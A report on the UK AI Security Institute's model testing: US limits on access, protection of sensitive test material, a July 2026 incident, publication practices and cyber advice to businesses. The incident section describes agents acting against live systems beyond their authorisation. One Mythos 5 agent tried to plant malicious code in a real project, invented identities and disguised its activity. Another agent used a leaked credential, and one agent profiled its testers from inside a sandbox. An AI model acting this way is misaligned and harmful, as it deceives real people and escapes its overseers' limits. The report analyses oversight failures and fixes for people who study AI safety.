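On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

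An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. The White House did not respond, and OpenAI declined to comment. The report of the request is therefore well supported by anonymous sources in both governments, but neither government had confirmed it publicly.

Politico had described a delay until the Americans finished their review, but some reports made the request sound more absolute. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not be given the models launched on 22 September, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Because these models were already public, AISI could presumably have used them like any other customer. But it would have missed the chance to find problems before launch, and customers do not get versions without safeguards.

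A delay can prevent AISI from testing a model before release, just as a ban would. Suppose a company finishes a model four weeks before its planned release, and AISI gets access only after the American review. If the review takes two weeks, AISI has two weeks left for testing. If it takes all four, AISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

The senior American official gave two reasons: the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official also claimed that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had received early access to GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, but that could still fit the policy, because the Americans may have finished their review of Astra in time for AISI to test it before release.

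The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software is safest when few people have it, because each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. A short head start would also give American agencies time to fix the most serious problems. The argument for excluding AISI is weaker over a longer period, because Britain uses much of the same software and also needs time to prepare.

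A second team may also find problems that the first one missed, which matters more if the first team is small. The American government's AI testing centre, known as CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press report that N+ published in Spanish as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The US may use other agencies for its reviews, and it could share their findings with Britain privately. But AISI could not have replaced its own tests with the centre's public reports.

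The British government responded mildly. It said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". It neither confirmed nor denied the request. The timing was awkward, because Burnham had met Trump two days before Politico's report and had spent the week promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety. Public criticism might have made it harder to recover the access.

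### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again give AISI their models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

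The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the strongest public evidence that AISI had current models in October, because he is the responsible minister and named a specific model. But Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement does not show that AISI had received anything new from those two companies.

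Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He gave this reassurance although ministers had never publicly accepted that AISI had lost access more widely.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The actual interruption could have been shorter or longer, because the White House may have made its request well before Politico heard about it. By 11 October, AISI had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

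AISI's results from 1 December are better evidence about OpenAI because they covered GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one AISI tested in September, with its safeguards off. OpenAI was therefore still giving AISI more access than an ordinary customer gets, although it is unclear whether AISI had the model before its release. AISI said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models. It is still unknown whether AISI has ever received Mythos 5.1.

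Access remained voluntary at the end of November. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, according to 10 Downing Street. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to OpenAI's. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The autumn Budget provided £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This funding can pay for more testers and better tests, but it doesn't require companies to submit models.

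### What the agencies can do without the model

British expertise is of little use for testing a model that AISI cannot obtain. A Dstl chemist can recognise a dangerous answer only if someone can ask the model the question. The NCSC can help AISI build a realistic network, but AISI will learn nothing about Mythos 5.1 from it unless the model attacks it. Knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks does not let anyone predict exactly what a new model can do, which is why it is tested.

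The agencies could still help AISI prepare by improving its tests while it waits, or by using older models to estimate what the next one might be able to do. AISI can also study models that anyone can download, and no government can take back a copy AISI already has. The best of these are only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so they are useful for research, but they are too far behind to provide a warning before a new closed model comes out.

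Once a model is on public sale, AISI can test it as a customer. This would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it to the public at launch. It probably would not work for other models that companies consider too dangerous for general release, and the agencies' knowledge would matter most for those models.

Building models in Britain would only partly reduce the dependence. The government told the Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. A successful British developer could give AISI a frontier model that no foreign government could withhold. AISI would still need access to American models, because people in Britain would use them and attackers could use them against Britain. A law requiring companies to submit their models would also help only partly, because it could not make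 an American company break an American export ban.

The agencies' expertise may be more useful as a reason for companies to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI can hire excellent biologists and security researchers, but they cannot easily hire people with current access to British secrets about weapons programmes and hostile states. If AISI can use that knowledge to find dangers they would miss, the companies have a stronger reason to keep providing models, and to ask Washington for permission to do so.

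## How are the tests and their sensitive material protected?

Companies are more likely to give AISI access to an unreleased model, and agencies to share secret knowledge with it, if they trust it to keep that material safe. Test results can also be sensitive, because they may reveal what a dangerous model does well or how to get round its safeguards. AISI has published a good deal about how it contains AI agents, but much less about how it protects secret questions and results.

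### The developer's model

The most valuable part of an unreleased model is its weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model and remove its safeguards. Outside testers usually work with a copy on the developer's computers, so AISI normally doesn't hold the weights. An intruder who took over a tester's account could still use the model, and AISI's accounts would be attractive targets because some give access to versions with safeguards switched off.

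AISI can quickly cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, as it did when it discovered a serious problem in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It therefore has some central control over who uses them, but how many people normally have access is not public.

RUSI (2026) examined the general problem of outside access with 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies, and produced a matrix of access types, their risks and ways to reduce those risks. Treating each type separately makes sense because the risks vary so much. For example, a tester who can only send prompts cannot copy the weights, but also cannot study what happens inside the model.

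### Isolated test environments

AI agents create a further problem because they run programs as well as answer questions. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that AISI runs those programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. The sandbox protects AISI and the outside world from the agent, but it does not protect the model from theft, because the model may be on the company's computers while the sandbox is on AISI's.

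AISI also studies how sandboxes fail. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of one common type of sandbox. The next month, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and taken steps to hide where the agent was. Without escaping, the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

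An agent that knows who is testing it may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. If the sandbox has an internet connection, the agent could also pass on what it has learned.

### Secret knowledge in the questions

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that state bodies are uniquely able to build information into tests of national security risks. AISI, with partners such as Dstl and the NCSC, may have put non-public knowledge into some of its questions or marking schemes. It is unknown whether any of it is classified.

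AISI's private chemistry and biology questions would need protection even if they contained no secrets, because a model can learn leaked questions during training. Suppose a model would normally answer 40% of 280 questions correctly, but 70 of them leak and it learns the answers. It then gets those 70 right, plus 84 of the other 210, and its score rises to 55%. The government would mistake the effect of the leak for an increase in the model's capability.

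A leaked marking scheme could do more harm than leaked questions, because it shows which answers are right, while the questions may show only what worries the government.

By February 2024, AISI had partnered with 22 organisations to enable its evaluations, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Each partner that writes or marks test questions adds to the risk of a leak. The public does not know which partners handle the most sensitive material or what rules they follow.

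AISI usually tests a model on the company's computers, so it has to send its questions there. Even if the company promises not to keep a question, the question has still left the government's systems. Classified information can only be held on approved computers, so testers probably cannot ask classified questions this way.

Testers could sometimes keep the secret out of the question. For example, if only classified work shows which of five published methods is practical, a tester could ask the model to compare all five and have a cleared expert mark the answer on a government computer. This would not work if the question had to describe the secret, such as a problem that delayed a state weapons programme. Using AI markers would also be a problem, because the marking scheme has to go to the computer running the marking model. AISI has used AI markers for some laboratory protocols, but it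 is unclear where they ran or whether those marking schemes were sensitive.

### Classified computers

A classified computer could hold the questions, the marking schemes and the model together. AISI's chemistry and biology team was seeking access to such computers in the summer of 2026. AISI advertised for a programme manager whose work with government partners would include "scoping requirements for access for classified compute". It also wanted someone who could work within "classified constraints" and balance security against openness and speed.

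Scoping requirements means working out what computing the team needs, for what purpose and at which level of classification. A team usually does this before it gets access, or when it wants more. The advert is therefore good evidence that the team wanted classified computing, but it does not show that the team was already running models on it.

Without any help from an AI company, the team could use classified computers to store marking schemes, analyse sensitive results or run models that anyone can download. It could also use them to run the biological tools it studies, since many are small enough to run on modest hardware.

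Testing a company's closed model would be harder because the company would have to install a copy, including the weights, on a computer it does not control, and could no longer end the test by closing an account. A classified computer may be harder to break into than an ordinary one, but the company would have to trust the government on that. Moving the test there would therefore protect the government's secrets but put the company's at greater risk. It is unknown whether anyone has tested a developer's unreleased model on a classified UK system.

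### The results

A detailed record of a test can be as sensitive as the questions. It may include prompts that bypass a safeguard, which would help attackers until the company fixed the weakness. It may also include an answer to a dangerous question that an expert has marked correct. AISI can publish an average score without revealing either.

Confidential findings have to reach people who can act on them. The UK government has said that findings inform AISI's dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, all of whom must then protect them too. The clearest evidence of a secure route abroad is in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October. Britain and Canada agreed to improve how they share information on AI security, including through Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting". These are presumably existing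 intelligence-sharing systems. The two countries did not specify that they would use them for test results, although that would be an obvious use.

Secrecy can also cause harm. If AISI finds that a model can exploit a weakness in widely used software, its maintainers need to know. Too much secrecy could leave them unaware of a weakness that an attacker finds independently.

### The incident of July 2026

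From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against live systems or people without AISI's authorisation.

AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, from which the rest of this table follows:

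| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to persuade the people in charge to accept the code, and contacted real people directly. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), this began when Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

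A maintainer of the project rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how often the model would go out of bounds elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. If AISI had cleared everything away between runs, fewer agents might have gone out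 of bounds.

It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and AISI described the evidence as mixed. The effect on the people who received the messages was the same either way, but the answer matters for understanding the model. An agent that thought everything was part of the exercise would have been confused, while one that knew otherwise would have been willing to deceive real people to finish a task.

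### Which assumptions failed

AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI says it did not reconsider that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI also relied on the models to infer the limits of the exercise. Its instructions named the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had thought this unnecessary because the developers had trained the models to behave as intended.

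AISI had also assumed that the task could be solved within the rules. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, but this is only part of the explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that it had "caught it and stopped it quickly". The response was quick once the alert came, but some of the activity had begun up to three days earlier. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline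 from AISI's technical report, which shows that the most serious sequence lasted more than 34 hours.

AISI had deliberately left the sandbox's internet access open. The sandbox did not fail, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems, so stronger protection for those systems would not have helped. Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and thought that, with the classifiers also off, attacks on real targets were to be expected. His criticism is hard to answer because AISI was already using detailed network controls in its other evaluations but had left them out of the tests in which agents were supposed to behave like attackers.

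OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own in the preceding weeks, and OpenAI reported another on the same day as AISI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that treating incidents with different causes as if they were the same would lead to the wrong remedies. The differences are substantial:

| Tests | Did the testers intend internet access? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | AISI did not limit what agents could do online |
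| Tests of OpenAI models by Irregular, a security company | No | A configuration mistake connected the models to the internet, and a fictional target shared its name with a real website |
| Outside tests of Anthropic models | Apparently not | Configuration mistakes allowed models to break into three real organisations |
| OpenAI's internal test | Apparently not | Agents exploited weaknesses in the test environment to reach Hugging Face, an AI development platform |

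Checking the configuration would have helped Irregular but would not have prevented AISI's incident, because the connection AISI's agents used was there on purpose.

### The response

AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July. It told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery and a day before both organisations published their accounts. That is a long time for a company not to know that one of its models had acted against outsiders, although AISI may have wanted to establish the facts first. OpenAI then announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or lower safeguards and the rules for reporting incidents. Future testers may therefore face stricter conditions.

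Despite the pause, AISI had published more cyber results by 28 September. It had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its permitted scope, this time in a simulation.

In its incident report, AISI committed itself to three changes:

- **Internet access.** AISI would build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and staff would have to justify connecting a test to the internet.
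- **Monitoring.** New systems would watch each evaluation as it ran and could flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design.** AISI would plan for capable models to go beyond their instructions and limit in advance what they could do. It would also check that each task was solvable by the intended route.

On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. AISI had allowed internet access in earlier cyber tests too, so the search could change how unusual the July incident appears. The nonprofit METR was to carry out an independent review, but the two organisations had not settled its scope when AISI published its report.

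In a public statement on the recent incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for "real-time oversight" and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. He did not single out AISI, but its monitoring had exactly this weakness. The NCSC would be a natural adviser on the changes because it helped review the security of the Zero Energy range, but it is unknown whether it helped AISI redesign the tests.

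Narayan's plan of 12 October gives the NCSC a clearer role. The NCSC, AISI and the digital department would develop procedures to contain incidents involving AI agents and, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, to support the people affected. Such support would be useful after an incident like July's, in which strangers received malicious messages from a government test. The plan is part of wider preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, described in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

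Narayan also promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including provisions for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI's July incident would fit most definitions of a near miss, but it is unclear whether the law would apply to the government's own tests. Neal Swaelens, the head of a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless organisations also watched what their agents were doing. AISI could not have reported the incident on 25 July, because it did not know about it until the 28th.

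### Realism and containment

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI planned to make its tests more realistic by simulating networks that respond to attacks as they happen. These extra defences would be inside the test range, so they would not conflict with containment. Real people are at risk only when the range is connected to the outside.

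The argument for that connection is that real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up newly discovered weaknesses. If a model fails without the internet but would succeed with it, the government could wrongly conclude from an isolated test that a dangerous model is safe. That mistake could hurt far more people than the July incident did.

The July test did not need unrestricted access. The intended solution was inside the simulated networks, and AISI told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions had not been necessary to complete the task. AISI could have supplied many tools in advance, or allowed downloads only from approved sites. An agent might then have missed an unusual tool that a real attacker would have found. Its score could have been slightly too low as a result, but that seems acceptable if it keeps strangers out of the test.

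Programmers use GitHub, where much of the July activity took place, to publish code and talk to each other as well as to download software. If GitHub were on a list of approved sites, the controls would have to let an agent download a tool without letting it post a message.

Real-time monitoring gives agents more freedom but protects less well, because a message can reach its target before a person reads the alert, and it can't be recalled. Automatic blocking is faster, but it may also stop a harmless step and make the model look less capable. Turning the companies' classifiers back on would be worse, because they would block the simulated attacks AISI is trying to measure. A network control avoids that problem by letting the agent attack anything inside the range but nothing outside it.

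AISI could also simulate the parts of the internet that an agent might misuse. It did something similar in its September test of GPT-6 Astra, where it could watch the model attack forbidden targets without harm to anyone. But a model may notice the simulation and behave differently. A live connection does not fully solve this, since AISI could not tell how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional exercise. The live internet may therefore add less realism than it appears to, which strengthens the case for using it only when a test cannot work without it.

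## Who receives the findings, and how much is published?

AISI's findings go to the model's developer, the British government, allied governments and the public. Officials have named these audiences several times but have said little about what each one receives. AISI publishes only part of its work. Since spring 2026 it has published detailed cyber results for named models, but its published results on chemistry and biology are much less detailed.

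### What each audience receives

The developer can act on a finding most directly. According to its research agenda, the AI Security Institute tells companies about the dangerous abilities and weak safeguards it finds, and advises them on how to reduce particular risks. The UK government says this helps companies consider the risks when deciding how to release a model. To repair a safeguard, engineers need to see the prompts that got past it, so a useful report to the developer has to contain more than a public one.

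The developer may still not receive everything. If an expert with security clearance marked a model's answer wrong because of something they knew only from classified work, AISI could give the developer the mark but withhold the reason. It is unknown whether this has happened.

AISI calls its work with the British government "state awareness", which means keeping decision-makers informed enough to choose sensible policies. The agenda lists the rest of the UK government and "national security partners" among the main recipients of the findings. It is unclear whether those partners read complete test records, short summaries or only the results of tests they helped to design. The difference could matter because a Dstl biologist who reads a model's answers might notice a danger that a summary leaves out.

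The NCSC gets at least some of the findings. AISI explained in its post on the doubling time that it measures cyber abilities to help governments prepare, and then works with organisations such as the NCSC that advise businesses. AISI also planned to share its test results on crime with other parts of government so that the police could decide where to focus.

Officials can also get a result well before the public does. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. It published the estimate in May, but ministers had already cited a similar figure in April. AISI also briefs the Prime Minister, and in November it published one of these briefings, a letter, at Burnham's request.

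AISI's agenda names the US government alongside British bodies as a main recipient of its findings, and puts other governments and the international network of AI safety institutes in a wider group. But AISI wrote this in May 2025, well before the White House reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. It is not publicly known whether AISI still sends its findings to Washington or receives any in return. It is also unclear whether the Five Eyes channels in Britain's agreement with Canada carry test results.

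The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including the NCSC, issued a joint warning in June 2026 titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. Their leaders predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They could have based this on shared test results, but public information would also have supported it. The warning is therefore good evidence that the allies agree about the threat, but weak evidence that they see AISI's unpublished findings.

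### Public reports since 2024

AISI published its first results in May 2024, covering five models that it did not name. It found that several of the models could answer chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, and that simple jailbreaks worked on all five. Because the models were unnamed, readers could not tell which company had the most to fix, or check AISI's results against anyone else's tests of the same model.

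Late that year AISI and its American counterpart published reports on two named models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, cyber and software development, and compared the model with earlier ones. Both came out after the model went on sale, so they could inform customers but not warn them in advance. They are a useful precedent for AISI publishing biology results about a named commercial product.

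The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combined two years of tests. It could therefore show how fast models were improving, which a report on one model cannot do, but it was less useful for judging whether a particular model was dangerous. The UK government gave several reasons for publishing it, including to "cut through hype and misinformation" and to give the public visible proof of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The last reason is partly promotional, but the contents were not especially flattering to the industry, since AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested.

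AISI's 2026 cyber reports name the models again and describe the tests more precisely. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI gave the number of attempts and the token limit for each group of results. On the two harder levels of its capture-the-flag challenges, for example, each model's score is an average of five runs with up to 50 million tokens. At the easier levels, older models had ten runs and newer ones had five. Outsiders can use these details to work out how uncertain a score is.

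In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, with closed models on The Last Ones, and described the simulated network as having about 20 computers in four sections. AISI has also disclosed flaws in some of its tests. Its December technical report on Zero Energy disclosed the range's missing protections and the configuration mistake that had made it easier.

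The same report gave the typical time and cost of a successful run for each model. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models had the same success rate, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference. AISI did not measure how much either model could help a human attacker, so even its most detailed public report has no estimate of this uplift.

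AISI decides which results to publish, and it may have tested some models without publishing anything about them. The lack of a report on a model is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

### What system cards add

A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests that the developer publishes with the model. Some cards mention AISI's work, in varying detail.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that AISI and its American counterpart had tested the model before release. Anthropic listed subjects of the tests, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the model's ability to act on its own, but did not report the findings there.

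OpenAI was more specific in its system card for GPT-5 three months later. AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training to refuse harmful requests, although a separate monitoring program flagged the answers. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it. OpenAI added that anyone developing such a method would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement of how serious the weakness was.

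Neither account mentions Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC, but this is only weak evidence that they were not involved, because a company deals with AISI and may never learn who wrote a question or marked an answer. The company would be more likely to know if someone from another agency had used its model directly, but it could have agreed not to say so.

A system card usually comes out with the model, when customers most need it, but the company chooses which findings to include and how to describe them. In its own reports, AISI can describe its tests in its own words, but it relies on companies for access and so has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

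### The missing section on dual-use science

AISI's research agenda lists six areas of risk. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society and AI's influence on people each have a section describing the problem, AISI's methods and its plans. The sixth area, dual-use science, has only a footnote saying that the document will not cover the details.

AISI gave no reason for the omission beyond its general statement that its work is sensitive. The subject still appears in other parts of the agenda. The safeguards testing team works with the dual-use science team to identify likely methods of attack, and another team develops methods to get the best possible performance out of models in that field.

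AISI has since published more. Seven months after the agenda, the Trends Report gave scores in chemistry and biology and described several kinds of test. In October 2026 AISI published the two studies of specialised biological tools, which named the models and described the methods in detail. The agenda alone would therefore make AISI look more secretive about the subject than it now is. There is still a large difference between this field and cyber:

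| | Cyber | Chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Layout and goals of the simulated networks, token limits, numbers of attempts and known faults | General types of test and sizes of the question sets; no details of high-risk tasks |
| Scores | Results for individual models on individual tests | Best scores and trends; an odds ratio for novices without the groups' sizes or success rates |
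| Model names | Named in the reports of 2026 | Named in the two reports of late 2024 and in the studies of biological tools, but not for the main results of 2025 |
| Agency involvement | The NCSC helped choose attack scenarios, reviewed the design of the hardest range and co-wrote advice | A job advert names Dstl as a partner; no published test credits it |

### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

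The obvious reason for the difference is that details about biological weapons are more dangerous to publish. Zero Energy is a fictional company's network, so a description of it does not tell an attacker how to get into a real one. If a test reveals a flaw in real software, the maker can usually fix it with an update. People cannot be protected from a new virus so easily, and a published solution to a problem in making one would remain useful to attackers for years.

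This is a good reason to keep the questions, marking schemes and models' answers secret, but not to leave out the statistics. The success rate missing from AISI's study of novices, for example, would not help anyone recover a virus. Hong and colleagues published the equivalent figures from their laboratory trial, with their expert board's approval.

Deciding whether to name models is harder. If AISI announced that one chatbot was much better than its rivals at helping novices with virology, would-be attackers would know which one to use. The same risk exists in cyber, where AISI has repeatedly named the most capable model. AISI also published biology results for named models in 2024. Those models were weaker, so naming the best one may be riskier now, but AISI has not made that argument publicly.

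Another possible reason AISI puts more effort into public cyber reports is that more people can use the findings. Almost every business has computers to protect, and the NCSC's job includes telling businesses how. Few people could act on a finding that a model is good at designing biological viruses, apart from its developer, health officials and companies that supply synthetic DNA, and AISI could tell them privately. The public still has an interest in the other results, because voters and MPs have to judge whether the government is taking the right precautions.

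Companies' commercial interests probably explain less. A developer might dislike a report that its model can take over a corporate network as much as one that its model helps people with dangerous biology. The access agreements could treat the two subjects differently, but any detailed agreements are private, so outsiders cannot check.

If the tests contain classified knowledge from Dstl, that could be another reason for the omission. But it cannot explain all of it, because AISI left the whole subject out of its agenda, including tests of ordinary laboratory knowledge that it later described in the Trends Report. The omission is therefore not evidence that Dstl supplied classified material.

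### From the test range to advice for defenders

The cyber results of spring 2026 are the clearest public example of what happens to findings after a test. They went from AISI to the NCSC, then to ministers and businesses, and some of the figures changed along the way.

In March AISI had results for seven models on its two cyber ranges, and it wrote an article with the NCSC on what they meant for network defenders. AISI introduced the article as the defensive counterpart to its research on attacks, and listed three ways AI could help defenders: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

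An anonymous wiki page, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, summarises the joint article. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, or 15.6 with more processing time. The best model 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two. A full attempt cost about £65, and the article concluded that attackers would increasingly be limited by money rather than skill.

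The article also reported that the models lost track of long operations, lacked specialist knowledge in areas such as cryptography, and set off security alerts that defenders of a well-monitored network would notice. Defenders also have an advantage because they can arrange and monitor their own network, while attackers have to adapt to whatever is there. This only helps organisations that know which computers they have, control who can use them and keep good records of activity. Automated responses to attacks are also risky, since a program that wrongly shuts down an important service could do more damage than the attack.

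At £65 an attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 got about halfway through the attack on average and never finished it. If a model finishes 3 attempts in 10, as Claude Mythos Preview later did, and each attempt still costs £65, a completed attack costs about £217 on average. The cost for Mythos Preview could be higher, because a more capable model may cost more to run. It would still be much less than paying a skilled person for several days.

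Some figures in the advice differ from those in AISI's own reports:

| Figure | In the advice | In AISI's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps by Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 15.6 of 32 (joint article) | 16 of 32 |
| Time a human expert would need for The Last Ones | About 14 hours (joint article) | About 20 hours |
| Cost of one attempt | About £65 (joint article) | Not in the April report |
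| Doubling time of cyber abilities | 4 months (ministers' letter) | 4.7 months |

The numbers of steps agree once AISI's figure is rounded, which suggests that the wiki page summarises the article accurately, but the estimates of how long a human would take differ. AISI gave 20 hours in both April and July, so it probably revised its estimate after the joint article, though neither report explains the change. The later estimate makes the same attack appear about 43% longer, so the result sounds more impressive, but it doesn't affect whether a model can finish the attack.

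The article's main finding, that no public model had completed the whole attack, also dated quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI found that it could complete the attack. The article's statement remained narrowly true for a short time because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, but a business reading it in mid-April would have got the wrong idea of what was possible.

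### The ministers' letter

On 15 April the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, and the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found Mythos to be much better at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, follow the NCSC's advice and sign up for its free warnings of possible attacks.

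The letter omits the most important limits of AISI's test, such as the lack of active defenders. AISI's public report stated these clearly, but busy executives are more likely to read a letter from two ministers than a technical post.

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, in AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI's published estimate was 4.7 months. Capabilities would increase eightfold in a year at the ministers' rate and about 5.9-fold at the published one. The ministers may have rounded the figure down, or AISI may have given them a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview.

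The doubling AISI estimated was also only in the length of cyber tasks that models can handle, but the ministers described it as a doubling of "frontier model capabilities", which sounds much broader. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who was the NCSC's first chief executive, thought that AISI had improved the public debate. He told The Record, in *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, that AISI's report showed hacking abilities improving even faster than people had thought, and that it clearly stated the test's limits. He compared Mythos to a brilliant striker who had so far played only against teams without a goalkeeper. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical of the alarm. He warned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat, and pointed out that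 people had issued similar warnings about previous AI tools.

The day after the letter, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, linked to both the letter and the joint article in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Businesses that followed the links could read about Mythos in one document and learn from the other that no public model had finished the attack.

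### The financial authorities

AISI's finding also came up as financial regulators were preparing to discuss Mythos. Narayan said that Mythos was the most capable model AISI had tested for cyber and the first to complete its cyber range. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, he later clarified that he meant a range simulating a corporate network. This mattered because Mythos Preview had at that time failed on AISI's other range.

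Narayan added that the government had "taken action" based on the findings, but did not say what it had done. City AM also reported that the heads of the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the NCSC would attend a meeting about Mythos the following week. Duncan Mackinnon, who is responsible for risk at the Bank, was to chair it as a session of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group.

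AISI was not among the reported participants. The NCSC could have explained AISI's findings to the regulators, just as it turns them into advice for businesses. But City AM reported only a plan to meet. There is no public confirmation that the meeting took place, and no public record of what the regulators decided. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned publicly that AI could create cyber risks for the whole financial system.

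### Did the findings change the advice?

The practical advice to businesses hardly changed. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. After the Zero Energy results in December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that his recommendations were not new either, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but he said organisations now needed to follow them more urgently.

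Even if AISI's elaborate tests don't change the advice to businesses, their main benefit may be persuading businesses to follow it. Officials have recommended software updates and backups for years, with uneven results, and a government test in which a model takes over a network may convince a board that had put off the expense. But this only works while the claims are accurate. If ministers leave out the limits of a test and the predicted attacks don't come, businesses may pay less attention to the next warning.

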